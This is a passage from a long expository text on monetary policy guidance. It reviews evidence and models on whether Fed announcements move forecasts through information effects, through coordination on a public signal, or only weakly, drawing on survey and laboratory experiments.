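The path factor accounts for most of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year yields. Nine of its ten largest values came on days when the FOMC issued a statement, which is good evidence that the committee's words matter.

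The size of the path factor doesn't show why the FOMC's statements matter, because it could be just as large after a believable promise as after a forecast of rapid growth. In January 2004 investors may have concluded that the FOMC had become less patient, or that it thought the recovery was stronger than they did. Gürkaynak and colleagues took the strong response of yields as a sign that the FOMC could commit to future rates. But they were surprised that share prices hardly fell, since higher expected rates should make shares less valuable. They suggested that the statements might also have made investors more optimistic about output and profits, which would offset much of the fall.

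### Growth forecasts that rise with expected rates

Campbell, Evans and colleagues found in 2012 that private forecasters tended to lower their unemployment forecasts when an announcement unexpectedly raised the path of future rates. News of tighter policy should have made them expect slower growth and higher unemployment.

*The Event-Study Activity Puzzle* (2017), a Chicago Fed article, compares Blue Chip forecasts before and after FOMC meetings between 1994 and 2010. When the policy rate that investors expected a year ahead rose by one percentage point on the day of an announcement, forecasts of annualized growth in the next quarter rose by 0.66 points, and unemployment forecasts fell by 0.21 points. The estimates for later quarters had the same signs but were not statistically significant. Changes in expected rates explained no more than about 5% of the variation in any of these forecasts.

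Nakamura and Steinsson found a stronger effect on growth forecasts. They measured the surprise in each scheduled announcement by combining the changes in five interest-rate futures over a 30-minute window around it. A surprise large enough to raise the one-year yield by one percentage point was associated with an increase of about 1.01 points in forecast growth (standard error 0.32). Their data cover 120 announcements from 1995 to 2014, excluding the worst of the financial crisis. Actual surprises were much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 points, so a typical one would correspond to a change of about 0.05 points in the growth forecast.

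They explain this with a model in which the FOMC tries to keep the real interest rate close to the natural rate. When the committee unexpectedly signals higher rates, people conclude that the natural rate is higher too. They estimate that about two-thirds of the increase in real rates after an announcement reflects a higher natural rate, and only one-third is a true tightening. If real rates rise by 0.3 points, for example, people believe the economy can bear 0.2 points of that without slowing. Expected growth can then rise even though policy has become somewhat tighter.

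Nakamura and Steinsson found support for this account in the Greenbooks. Surprise rate increases tended to come when the Greenbook forecast higher growth than the Blue Chip survey did, and the two forecasts tended to move closer together afterwards. This is what we would expect if private forecasters were learning from the FOMC.

They also point out that an information effect can overstate an announcement's influence on the economy. Suppose the FOMC reveals in March that growth is picking up, and official statistics would have shown the same thing in May. Growth forecasts rise in March, but most of the growth would have happened anyway. The announcement's only effect comes from what people did differently because they knew two months early. Even a forecaster that everyone believes may therefore have little effect on the economy if the facts are about to come out.

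In a 2016 paper on guidance since the crisis, Campbell and colleagues tried to measure the FOMC's private knowledge directly by subtracting Blue Chip forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation from the Greenbook's. These gaps explained 23% of the variation in how far announcements moved the policy rate expected a year ahead. The economists treated this part as Delphic guidance and estimated its effect on private forecasts separately from the rest.

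A one-point increase in the Delphic part went with a 2.88-point increase in forecast growth for the next quarter and a 1.18-point fall in forecast unemployment a year ahead. The remaining part had small effects, mostly in the direction that ordinary tightening would produce, and none was statistically significant. This appears to solve the puzzle, because growth forecasts rose after announcements that revealed the Fed's optimism and not after others. The result also fits poorly with the commitment view, because any Odyssean guidance would be in the remaining part, which didn't measurably change growth forecasts.

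The timing makes the result less convincing. The gaps from the previous FOMC meeting, some six weeks earlier, helped to explain the response of expected rates, but the gaps from the current meeting had no clear effect. Campbell and colleagues suggest that committee members need time to absorb the staff's analysis before a statement reflects it. But the staff often finished a Greenbook after the Blue Chip survey it was compared with, so some of the gap may just reflect public news that arrived in between. Private forecasters would have responded to that news even if the FOMC had published nothing.

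### Bauer and Swanson's alternative

Eric Swanson suggested an information effect as one possible explanation in 2005, but in 2023 he and Bauer made the most thorough case against it. They argue that the FOMC and private forecasters both respond to the same economic news, and that investors have often underestimated how strongly the FOMC would respond.

The Blue Chip survey is conducted in the first few business days of the month, while the average FOMC announcement comes on the seventeenth. Suppose forecasters expect growth of 2% when they fill in the survey. A few days later, a strong employment report persuades everyone that growth will be 2.3%. Investors expect the FOMC to respond by raising its rate 0.10 points more than it had planned, but it raises the rate 0.15 points more, a surprise of 0.05 points. In the next survey, the growth forecast is 0.3 points higher. A researcher who compares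 only the surprise with the two surveys would wrongly conclude that the FOMC, rather than the employment report, had made forecasters more optimistic.

Measuring the surprises in a narrow window around the announcement doesn't solve this problem, because the forecasts they are compared with still change over a whole month. Nakamura and Steinsson acknowledged that their results for growth forecasts needed a stronger assumption than their results for interest rates. They had to assume that the surprises were unrelated to anything else that changed the forecasts during the month.

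Bauer and Swanson reproduced the positive relationship in the same sample and identified the eight announcements that contributed most to it. Four came in March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008, when the economy was clearly weakening. The other four, including June 2003 and January 2004, came when it was strengthening. The January 2004 statement therefore fits their explanation as well as it fits the information view, because forecasters had good reason to raise their growth forecasts that month regardless of what the FOMC wrote.

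They then extended the data to 217 announcements from 1990 to 2019 and added measures of news available to forecasters, such as surprises in employment and inflation reports and recent changes in share and commodity prices. The table shows how a one-point surprise tightening relates to average forecasts for the next three quarters.

| Forecast | Effect expected from tighter policy | Estimate without news | Estimate with news |
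|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Higher | −0.39 points | +0.33 points |
| Economic growth | Lower | +0.33 points | −0.59 points |
| Inflation | Lower | +0.29 points | −0.04 points |

Once the regressions include the news, all three estimates have the sign that standard theory predicts, although the one for inflation is too close to zero to mean much. The regression for growth forecasts now explains 42% of their variation, up from 1%. These forecasts move mostly because of ordinary economic news, and FOMC surprises add little.

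News available before the announcement also predicts the surprises themselves, explaining between 12% and 20% of their variation. For example, a 10% rise in share prices over the previous three months predicts a surprise tightening of about 0.015 percentage points. If investors had known the FOMC's policy rule, they would already have allowed for such news. Bauer and Swanson cite other studies that found investors repeatedly underestimated how sharply the FOMC would react to the economy.

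Bauer and Swanson chose their variables mainly for how well they explained forecast revisions, and the results were similar in other sample periods. This makes it less likely that the variables predicted surprises only by chance, a danger Nakamura and Steinsson had warned about. A researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find some that appear to predict surprises.

In their explanation, investors still learn from an announcement how the FOMC responds to the economy, which matters because the FOMC sets the rate. A private institute has no policy rule for investors to discover, so it gains no influence from this kind of learning.

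### Asking the forecasters

In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson also surveyed the forecasters directly, writing to the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. Bauer and Swanson asked separately about the rate decision, the statement, the dot plot and the FOMC's economic projections, because forecasters might take a rate decision as news about policy but the projections as news about the economy.

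The respondents generally said they either kept their forecasts unchanged after an announcement or revised them in the conventional direction, lowering their growth forecasts when policy was tighter than expected. Many said they rarely revised at all, because they had usually learned what was coming from speeches by FOMC members.

This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on choosing the right statistical controls. But people can't always explain accurately why they changed their minds, and a chief economist might not want to admit to copying the Fed. The reply about speeches also allows for an information effect before the announcement. Bauer and Swanson limit their conclusions to FOMC announcements. They cite a study by Anna Cieslak and Andreas Schrimpf, which found that information about the economy played a fairly small part in FOMC announcements but a larger one in the committee's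 minutes and in speeches by the Fed's chair.

The panel is also an unusually well-informed audience. Most of these chief economists have a PhD and a team of economists, and several used to work at the Fed. The information effect should be weakest among people like them. A small manufacturer has much more to learn from the Fed's forecast, if the owner hears about it.

### Share prices and interest rates

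Researchers can look for information effects in share prices instead of monthly surveys. An unexpected tightening should lower share prices, because it makes borrowing more expensive and future profits less valuable. Good news about the economy should raise both share prices and interest rates. Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi used this difference in a 2020 study of the United States and the euro area, which Bauer and Swanson summarise. Jarociński and Karadi treated an announcement as a monetary shock if interest rates and share prices moved in opposite directions around it, and as an information shock if the two moved together. They estimated that output fell after a monetary tightening and rose after good news from the central bank.

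This approach avoids the problem with the Blue Chip surveys. A strong employment report from earlier in the month is already in share prices when the window opens, so it can't make shares and interest rates rise together half an hour later. The later rise in output also suggests that the announcements contained real information. It doesn't show that the announcements caused the rise, because a boom that a bank correctly foresees will happen even if nobody listens to the bank.

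According to Bauer and Swanson, Jarociński and Karadi's method finds only a few significant information shocks. Bauer and Swanson also compared how shares and exchange rates responded to the eight announcements behind the growth puzzle with how they responded to other announcements. The responses were essentially the same, but they should have differed if the eight announcements had revealed unusually important information about the economy.

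One of the largest surprises in the data of Gürkaynak and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with a strong information effect. On 3 January 2001 the FOMC unexpectedly cut its rate between scheduled meetings. The NASDAQ share index rose by 14% that afternoon, and press reports described investors as less worried about a recession, even though they could have concluded from the cut that the committee knew something alarming. Investors seem to have cared more about what the FOMC was doing for the economy than about what it might know.

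### Separating influence from shared news

Under Bauer and Swanson's explanation, a central bank's announcements and private forecasts can move together for decades without the bank influencing anyone's view of the economy. The information part of α in the response map would then be zero. The same could be true of any respected forecaster whose readers also follow the news, so we need evidence beyond this correlation to tell whether the forecaster influences them.

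The most direct method is to measure beliefs immediately before and after a forecast comes out. Daily or hourly forecasts would make this possible, but monthly surveys are too infrequent. Acosta (2021), in *The Perceived Causes of Monetary Policy Surprises*, gets closer by using newspaper text to measure how Fed announcements changed growth expectations. To separate monetary shocks from information shocks, he relies partly on a sudden change in the Fed's communication policy. Such a change helps because it alters how much people learn from the Fed without altering the economic news they get from elsewhere.

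In 2004, Faust, Swanson and Wright applied a similar idea to private forecasts of statistics that were about to be published, such as retail sales and consumer prices. According to Bauer and Swanson, FOMC announcements did not significantly change these forecasts, whereas other data releases such as the employment report did. This is evidence against an information effect in the short run. But Gürkaynak and colleagues pointed out that the test covered only surprises in the current rate, and that the path factor might reveal more.

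The bank's mistakes could provide a further test of whether it influences private forecasters. When the bank's forecast is right, private forecasters may have reached the same number from the same data. But suppose a spreadsheet error leads the bank to publish a growth forecast of 3% when its own methods would have given 2%. No public news justifies the higher number, so if private forecasts then rise towards 3%, the bank must have influenced them. Real cases are seldom this clear, but researchers could look for errors in a bank's forecasts that public data cannot explain and check whether private forecasters repeated them.

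The question remains open. Ai and Hu (2025) note that surprise changes in rates sometimes raise growth forecasts and share prices and sometimes lower them. They build a model in which the Fed has its own information, and report that the model's main predictions fit how asset markets respond to measured information shocks. An earlier study by Kurt Lunsford found signs of the information effect in the Fed's guidance from February 2000 to August 2003, but not from then until May 2006. Bauer and Swanson agree about the later years, but attribute the earlier pattern to the FOMC's reaction to the downturn of 2001 and the recovery of 2003.

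Bauer and Swanson's explanation is the more convincing one for scheduled announcements and professional forecasters since 1990. It accounts for the growth puzzle with news that forecasters certainly saw, and it fits what the forecasters say about themselves. It doesn't show that the information effect is zero, because the estimates combine any such effect with the ordinary effect of higher rates. The fall of 0.59 points in forecast growth could be a fall of about 0.8 points from tighter policy, partly offset by a rise of about 0.2 points from what the announcement revealed. Bauer and Swanson accept that a small information effect could be hidden in their results.

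The information view is therefore more plausible when the forecaster knows much more than its audience. The commercial forecasters Romer and Romer studied would have gained a great deal from reading the Greenbook. By the 2010s, their successors had little reason to think the Fed understood the economy better than they did.

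## The coordination view: guidance works because everyone watches the same forecast

Suppose a furniture maker has to decide how much to expand next year. She wants to know how fast demand will grow and what her suppliers and the shops that stock her furniture expect. If they plan for a slump, she will be short of timber and orders, however good her own estimate is. A central bank's forecast helps her guess their plans even if she learns nothing new about demand from it, because they have seen it too and know that she has.

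On the coordination view, this is why people respond to guidance. Economists call a forecast like the bank's a public signal, meaning information that everyone sees and knows that others see. The furniture maker's order book is a private signal because only she sees it.

### Why a public forecast gets extra weight

The standard model comes from Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*. They based it on a comparison by John Maynard Keynes, who likened investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Each person in the model chooses a number and wants it to be close both to the truth and to the numbers others choose. The matching motive, r, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much people care about the others. The best choice is

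action = (1 − r) × expected truth + r × expected average action.

Let a be the precision of the public signal and b the precision of each private signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the signal's error. Someone who cares only about the truth gives the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). When people also want to match each other, the weight becomes

w = a / (a + b(1 − r)),

and the rest goes to the private signal. If both signals have a precision of 1, the public signal's weight is 0.50 when r is 0, 0.67 when r is 0.5 and 0.83 when r is 0.8.

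The extra weight comes from guessing what others think. Suppose the bank forecasts growth of 3%, the furniture maker's order book points to 1%, and she trusts the two equally. Her own best estimate is 2%. She knows that other firms have also seen the 3%, and she expects their order books to point to 2% on average, so she expects their average estimate to be 2.5%. She then expects them to think that the average estimate is 2.75%. Each further step gives a figure closer to the bank's 3%, and the more she wants to match the others, the more weight she puts on the later steps. With r at 0.5, she plans for growth of 2.33%, although her best estimate is still 2%.

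So people can follow a forecast they know is fairly poor. If the bank's forecast is only a quarter as precise as each firm's own information, firms that care only about accuracy would give it a weight of 0.20. When r is 0.8, the weight rises to 0.56. But a forecast that everyone knows is worthless has a precision of zero and gets no weight, unlike the empty signals in sunspot equilibria, which people do act on.

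The extra weight also depends on the forecast being public. If the bank gave every firm the same figure in secret, and each firm thought it was the only recipient, the weight would stay at 0.50 however much the firms wanted to match each other.

### How the forecaster's error reaches everyone

Averaging many firms' plans tends to cancel out the errors in their order books but not the bank's error, because every firm has used the same forecast. If growth will really be 2% and the bank publishes 3%, firms plan on average for 2.5% when r is 0, 2.67% when r is 0.5 and 2.83% when r is 0.8. The average plan is w times the forecast plus (1 − w) times true growth. This has the same form as the drift formula for the response map, with w as the forecast's influence. A stronger matching motive therefore gives the forecaster more influence without making it more accurate.

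The table gives the results when both signals have a typical error of one percentage point.

| Case | Disagreement among firms | Typical error of one firm's plan | Typical error of the average plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forecast, r = 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Forecast, r = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Forecast, r = 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Agreement among firms, the accuracy of their plans and their use of what they know do not always improve together. Publishing the forecast reduces disagreement in every case, and it makes each firm's plan more accurate than it was without a forecast. But as the matching motive grows, firms agree more and their plans become less accurate. The average of the firms' plans is less accurate than it was without a forecast, because firms give less weight to their own information. They still have that information,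 but because they act on it less, an outsider can learn less from their plans.

The zero in the first row is unrealistic because it requires firms' errors to be unrelated, and Morris and Shin acknowledge that private estimates usually share inputs. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

They also mention cases where officials or commentators worried about errors in published figures. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade statistics out of concern that errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile. Some observers thought flawed earnings data had led to needlessly tight credit in Britain in 1998.

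### Svensson's reply

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but showed that it usually supports more disclosure by central banks. Many readers had taken it as an argument for less.

Morris and Shin judge outcomes by how far people's actions are from the truth, on average, after squaring the distances. Matching doesn't count, because in their model one person's gain from it is another's loss. On this measure, making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if

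a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is zero or negative when r is 0.5 or less, so better public information always helps in that range. Its maximum is 1/8, reached when r is 0.75. A small improvement in the bank's forecast can therefore do harm only if each person's private information is more than eight times as precise as the forecast.

With r at 0.75 and private precision at 1, the average squared error is 1 without a forecast. It rises to 1.33 as the forecast's precision increases to 1/8, then falls, returning to 1 at a precision of 1/2 and reaching 0.68 when the forecast is as precise as the private information. Svensson thought central banks were well past the harmful range because they spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster does, and he cited Romer and Romer's finding that the Fed's forecasts were better. The evidence since 1990 fits equal precision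 better, but that is still enough for his conclusion.

He also cited models in which coordination is productive, for instance because firms gain when others invest too. In those models, more public information does more good than in Morris and Shin's. But people give public signals extra weight whether or not the outcome is good. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed for a broader class of economies that when people want to match each other, they respond more to public information and the economy as a whole becomes more volatile.

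### When the bank and the public share an error

Morris, Shin and Tong, in their 2006 reply of the same title, accepted Svensson's conclusions and added that if r is close to 1, a forecast may need to be nearly as precise as private information to be better than no forecast. Their main response was that the original model had left out a more serious problem by assuming that the errors in public and private information were unrelated. That assumption is wrong if everyone has absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom.

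Their example has a central bank and two people, whom we can think of as firms. Each firm averages a figure from the trade press with the result of its own survey. The bank has the same press figure and its own survey. All of these sources are equally accurate, and r is 0.5. If the bank publishes its best estimate, which is the average of its two sources, the variance of its error is 0.5. If it publishes only its survey, the variance is 1, so the forecast is half as precise. Yet the firms do better with the less precise forecast. Their average squared error is 0.35, compared with 0.39 when the bank publishes its best estimate, because the best estimate repeats a press error that is already in their own figures.

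This result depends on what the bank knows. Svensson replied that a bank could collect and average the firms' estimates, which would remove the errors in their individual surveys. If it combined that average with its own survey and published the result, the average squared error would fall to 0.20. The firms would ignore their own estimates because the forecast already contained everything useful in them. They would be more accurate and in complete agreement, but the bank could learn nothing by asking them what they expected.

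That worries Morris, Shin and Tong, because a central bank also watches markets and businesses to decide what to do next. The more it has shaped their beliefs, they write, the more it will see "merely its own reflection."

A different danger, which Morris and Shin raised in the conclusion of their 2002 paper, is that people stop collecting information. If research is expensive and firms give its results little weight, they have less reason to pay for it. When public and private signals are equally precise and r is 0.8, a firm's own research gets only a sixth of the weight in its plan. Svensson's calculation doesn't cover this, because it holds private precision fixed while the public forecast improves. Morris and Shin didn't model it either, so the concern remains plausible but unproven.

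### The hall of mirrors

When a central bank and markets learn from each other, the bank can mistake a reflection of its own views for new information. Ben Bernanke compared this to a hall of mirrors in 2004. *The Natural Rate of Interest Through a Hall of Mirrors* (Rungcharoenkitkul and Winkler, 2023) models the problem for the natural rate of interest, which nobody can observe. In the model, the bank and the public each estimate the rate from private information and from what the other does. Each knows that the other has useful information, but neither realises that its own actions also influence the other's estimate.

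As a simplified example of how an error grows, suppose the bank mistakenly lowers its estimate of the natural rate by 0.40 points, and each side responds to an unexpected change in the other's estimate by moving its own half as far. Investors lower their estimate by 0.20 points. If the bank understood that they were following it, the process would stop there. Instead, it treats their revision as new evidence and lowers its own estimate by another 0.10 points, investors follow with 0.05, and so on. The bank ends up 0.53 points too low and investors 0.27 points too low, with each side treating the other's revisions as support for its own.

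In the full model, the bank learns from output and inflation. When it cuts its rate sharply in a recession, the public concludes that the bank has probably seen signs of a lower natural rate, and spends less. The bank did not expect spending to be so weak, so it takes this as a sign that the natural rate has fallen and cuts again. A surprise cut of 0.25 percentage points immediately lowers the public's estimate of the natural rate by more than 0.15 points, and the estimate is still about 0.05 points too low ten quarters later.

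Rungcharoenkitkul and Winkler chose a series of temporary shocks that made the model reproduce US output and inflation after 2008. Nothing that determines the true natural rate changed in the simulation, but the bank's estimate of it still fell by almost two percentage points over the decade, close to the fall in a widely used statistical estimate. The same mechanism worked in reverse after the pandemic. High inflation and rising rates led the simulated public to raise its estimate by about half a percentage point between 2021 and 2023, as private forecasters did in the Blue Chip survey. That statistical estimate fell slightly over the same period, although others rose.

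The simulations show that feedback could have produced most of the decline in estimates after 2008, but slower productivity growth, longer lives and greater demand for safe assets could also have lowered the natural rate. The two economists agree that these causes are hard to tell apart in practice.

The paper also compares different communication policies. The bank's and the public's estimates are closest together under the policy where both are least accurate. In the basic version, the public's estimate has a typical error of 1.57 percentage points, the bank's has one of 1.51, and the typical gap between the two is 0.50. If the bank announces its estimate exactly, the errors rise slightly, to 1.59 and 1.54, and the gap shrinks to 0.49. If it follows a rule that reveals nothing about its estimate, the errors fall to 1.54 and 1.43, but the gap widens to 0.81.

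These differences in accuracy are small. Even if both sides fully understood that they were learning from each other, their typical errors would still be 1.41 and 1.45 points. Most of the error in the model arises because the natural rate is hard to estimate, and the hall of mirrors adds roughly a tenth to the public's error and less to the bank's. The hall of mirrors can do more damage near the lower bound. In one simulated slump, the fall in the estimated natural rate uses up the bank's remaining room to cut, and the policy rate is stuck at its lower bound for about eight quarters, whereas without the misunderstanding it stays just above the bound.

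### Evidence from markets and forecasters

Private information is hard to observe, so researchers have looked for indirect signs that guidance changes how people use it. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?*, studied Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2016, when the policy rate was 1% or lower. They measured how two-year government yields moved from an hour before to an hour after each of 4,919 releases of economic statistics. Credible guidance should make yields less sensitive to news, since investors already know what the bank will do.

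They also measured how much professional forecasters disagreed about short-term interest rates three months ahead, using the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the forecasts. The table shows their estimates for each type of guidance. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and typical good news means a surprise of one standard deviation.

| Guidance in force | Rise in two-year yield after typical good news | Disagreement about rates |
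|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 basis points | 0.23 points |
| Open-ended, such as "for an extended period" | 0.49 basis points | 0.20 points |
| A date up to 18 months away | 0.94 basis points | 0.14 points |
| A date more than 18 months away | 0.13 basis points | 0.11 points |
| Tied to economic conditions | 0.10 basis points | 0.16 points |

Guidance tied to a distant date or to economic conditions made yields much less sensitive to news and reduced disagreement. Open-ended guidance had no clear effect on either. Guidance tied to a near date more than doubled yields' response to news, which is surprising. An eight-month promise leaves most of a two-year bond's life uncovered, so we would expect yields to keep responding to news, but no more than they did without guidance.

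Ehrmann and colleagues explain this with a model in which investors learn from prices. Each investor does some research on the economy and trades on it, so the price of a bond combines what many investors have found. Guidance makes the future policy rate depend less on the economy, so investors rely less on their research when they trade, and prices reflect less of it. With less to learn from prices, investors pay more attention to official statistics. Strong guidance settles so much about future rates that this loss hardly matters, but weak guidance can leave investors more uncertain than before.

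Nobody in this model wants to match anyone else, so public information can crowd out private information even without Keynes's beauty contest, as long as people learn by watching what others do. Stronger guidance always reduces disagreement in the model, even where it makes each investor more uncertain, so a researcher who looked only at disagreement would conclude that the guidance had worked.

But the result for near dates is fragile. When Ehrmann and colleagues extended their data to 2018, it disappeared in periods when the central bank was also buying assets. Nearly all the distant dates come from the United States, so the contrast between near and distant dates may partly reflect differences between countries. In a published comment on the paper, Campbell (2019) found the international evidence very useful but advised caution about this finding in particular. The evidence on disagreement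 doesn't show a clear difference between near and distant dates either. Near dates reduced disagreement by an estimated 0.09 points and distant dates by 0.12, and only the second estimate is statistically significant.

A believable promise would also reduce disagreement about rates, so that effect isn't specific to the coordination view. People who agree about rates may also still disagree about the economy. Ehrmann and colleagues cite a study by Philippe Andrade and others which found that under guidance, forecasters agreed more about future interest rates but less about the economic outlook. Some may have taken the guidance as a promise and others as a gloomy forecast.

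Monica Jain and Christopher Sutherland studied the accuracy of private forecasts and the disagreement among them in 23 countries. When central banks published forecasts of inflation and growth, private forecasts of inflation and growth generally became neither more accurate nor more alike, but private forecasts of short-term interest rates became both. This fits the commitment view at least as well as the coordination view, because a bank's economic forecasts contain clues about the one variable it controls. If shared attention were enough to bring forecasts together, publishing inflation forecasts should have done more to bring private inflation forecasts together.

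### Laboratory economies

In a laboratory, researchers can publish a projection in one economy and withhold it in an otherwise identical one. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, recruited 168 students in Canada and divided them into 24 groups of seven. Each group played two rounds of 30 periods. In each period, the students forecast the next period's inflation and output gap, and a computer calculated what happened in the economy partly from the group's median forecasts. The students earned more for accurate forecasts.

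Six groups received no projections. Six saw the bank's projection of its interest rate, and another six saw its projections of inflation and output. Both kinds of projection assumed that people forecast rationally. The last six groups also saw projections of inflation and output, but these assumed that people partly extrapolate from the recent past, as participants in earlier experiments had done. All the students had the equations that governed the economy and knew the current shock, so in principle they could have worked out the rational projections themselves.

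The table gives averages across groups, in percentage points, for the second round, when the students had some experience.

| Projection published | Disagreement about output | Error in output forecasts | Disagreement about inflation | Error in inflation forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Interest rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Inflation and output, rational | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
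| Inflation and output, backward-looking | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Rational projections of inflation and output cut the students' disagreement about output by more than two-thirds, but their output forecasts were no more accurate. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because disagreement varied greatly between the groups without projections. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen write in their introduction that these projections led to significantly smaller errors, but their comparisons between groups show no significant improvement. Copying the bank's output projections could hardly have helped much, since they were wrong by almost 0.8 points on average.

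The projections made the economy steadier. Without them, inflation was 50% more variable than it would have been if everyone had forecast rationally. With the rational projections of inflation and output, it was only 4% more variable. The students had stopped chasing recent trends, so their forecasts no longer amplified each shock. The bank's projection of its interest rate steadied the economy less reliably, probably because the students had to work out for themselves what it implied for inflation and output. This matters in practice because the BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) reports that more central banks are publishing projections of their own policy rates.

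The backward-looking projections did harm. Students copied them almost exactly in more than 40% of their inflation forecasts, and others apparently expected this and forecast even larger swings in inflation. Inflation became 2.4 times as variable as under rational forecasting, and errors in inflation forecasts rose by about half. The bank had based its projections on a realistic view of how people forecast, but publishing them gave people a worse forecast to coordinate on. Students became less likely to use these inflation projections after large errors, but they kept using the rational ones even when those had recently been wrong.

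The experiment can't show whether projections crowd out private information, because the students had none. Everyone in a group saw the same history and the same shocks. The experiment also doesn't show why the students used the projections. They may have wanted to match the others or to avoid the arithmetic.

A related experiment separates these motives. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* compares people who forecast alone with people in groups, where each person's best forecast depends on what the others forecast. Those who forecast alone trusted the bank's projections significantly less, although the projections would have saved them just as much work. This is the most direct evidence for the coordination view, and it suggests that people followed the projections largely because they expected others to. People also trusted a projection less when the bank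 published a range of likely outcomes with it, perhaps because a single number is easier to coordinate on.

Coordination can also fail if too few people use the forecast. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen describe earlier experiments by Oleksiy Kryvtsov and Petersen, in which the bank published projections of its interest rate. Inflation became more stable in some groups where many people used the projections from the start. Where only a few did, the projections caused confusion and expectations became less stable.

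## The limited-influence view: few people listen, and trust can be lost

The students in Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's experiment had the bank's projections on their screens and earned more for accurate forecasts. Few people outside a laboratory are in that position. The furniture maker can plan next year's production without looking up the central bank's forecast. If she assumes her suppliers haven't looked it up either, the forecast won't help her guess their plans.

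On the limited-influence view, this is the normal case. Central banks move traders, who watch every announcement, but hardly reach the households and firms whose choices make up most of the economy. In January 2004 a single changed phrase moved yields within half an hour. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve announced a much bigger change, a strategy of letting inflation run above 2% for a while after periods below it. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues used a daily survey of US households to see who noticed (*Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*). The share who had heard any news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard about the announcement were no more likely than anyone else to identify the new strategy correctly.

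This counts against the commitment view, because the new strategy resembled the one Eggertsson and Woodford had recommended, and it could help in a slump only if people understood it.

### What happens when households do hear

Households may ignore central banks because they don't hear them or because they don't care. A randomized experiment can separate these explanations by giving people the information. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018, all from households that scan their purchases for the research firm Nielsen. When asked what inflation rate the Fed was aiming for, fewer than 20% correctly answered 2%, and almost 40% answered 10% or more. The question had no "don't know" option, so many of these answers were probably guesses.

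The economists asked people to forecast inflation over the next year, randomly assigned them to nine groups, showed each group one piece of information, and asked again. A control group saw nothing. For six of the groups, the table shows how many percentage points further the average forecast moved than the control group's did.

| Information shown | Immediately | After three months | After six months |
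|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed's 2% target | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The FOMC's inflation forecast of 1.9% | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| The full FOMC statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article on the same meeting | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| The recent rise in gasoline prices | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| US population growth of 2% | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

A single sentence about the target lowered the average forecast by a full point, so these people were willing to listen. The last row, included as a check, shows that merely seeing a low number accounts for some of this drop but not most of it. But the effects were largely gone after three months, and none of the six-month estimates in the table is statistically significant. People seem to have forgotten what they read. Those who had learned the Fed's target still had slightly more accurate beliefs about it three months later,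 but by six months there was no clear difference.

The newspaper article had less than half the effect of the statement it reported on, and people with no education beyond high school didn't respond to it. Coibion and colleagues think readers distrusted the source, though the two texts also differed in content. Most people who hear about an FOMC meeting do so through the news, so the article's smaller effect is probably more realistic.

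Firms set prices and hire workers, so their inattention would matter even more, but there is less evidence on them. The same paper cites experiments in which managers in New Zealand and Italy strongly revised their inflation forecasts when researchers told them about recent inflation or the central bank's target. The limited data on American firms look much like the data on households.

### Guidance about distant years

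*Forward Guidance and Household Expectations* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which tested forward guidance itself. In March 2019, the researchers gave 22 groups of Americans different facts about interest rates and inflation. Some people learned only that the policy rate was 2.5%. Others also saw FOMC projections that ran to the end of 2019, to 2021, or into the longer run. Everyone then answered questions about current and future 30-year mortgage rates.

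People who learned about policy rates still gave about 80% weight to their earlier beliefs. A household that expected a mortgage rate of 6% and took the guidance to imply 4% would have lowered its expectation to about 5.6%. The response was about the same whether people saw only the current policy rate or projections several years ahead.

The level of the projections mattered a little. Some groups saw the higher end of the FOMC's range and others the lower end, about 0.70 percentage points apart on average. Their expected mortgage rates differed by at most 0.09 points, and usually less. Inattention is only part of the reason, because the economists calculate that even a well-informed investor would change their expected 30-year rate by only about 0.12 points in response to such a gap. Most of the loan's life comes after the period the projections cover. Households that gave the news a 20%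 weight would change their expected rate by 0.02 or 0.03 points.

These results fit the repaired models, in which people discount the distant future, better than the standard one.

Guidance about the policy rate had a much larger effect on beliefs about inflation. People gave their earlier views of inflation a weight of only 10% to 20%, about as little as when the economists told them about inflation directly. They seem to have treated the policy rate as a clue to inflation, which is an information effect among people who really did know less than the Fed. But expected inflation and expected interest rates tended to move in the same direction, so the real rate people perceived changed less than it otherwise would have.

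One group learned only that the current mortgage rate was 4.6%. Its members adopted that number almost completely, and most also used it for later years. This effect also faded fastest. People apparently respond most to a price they might pay, but soon forget even that.

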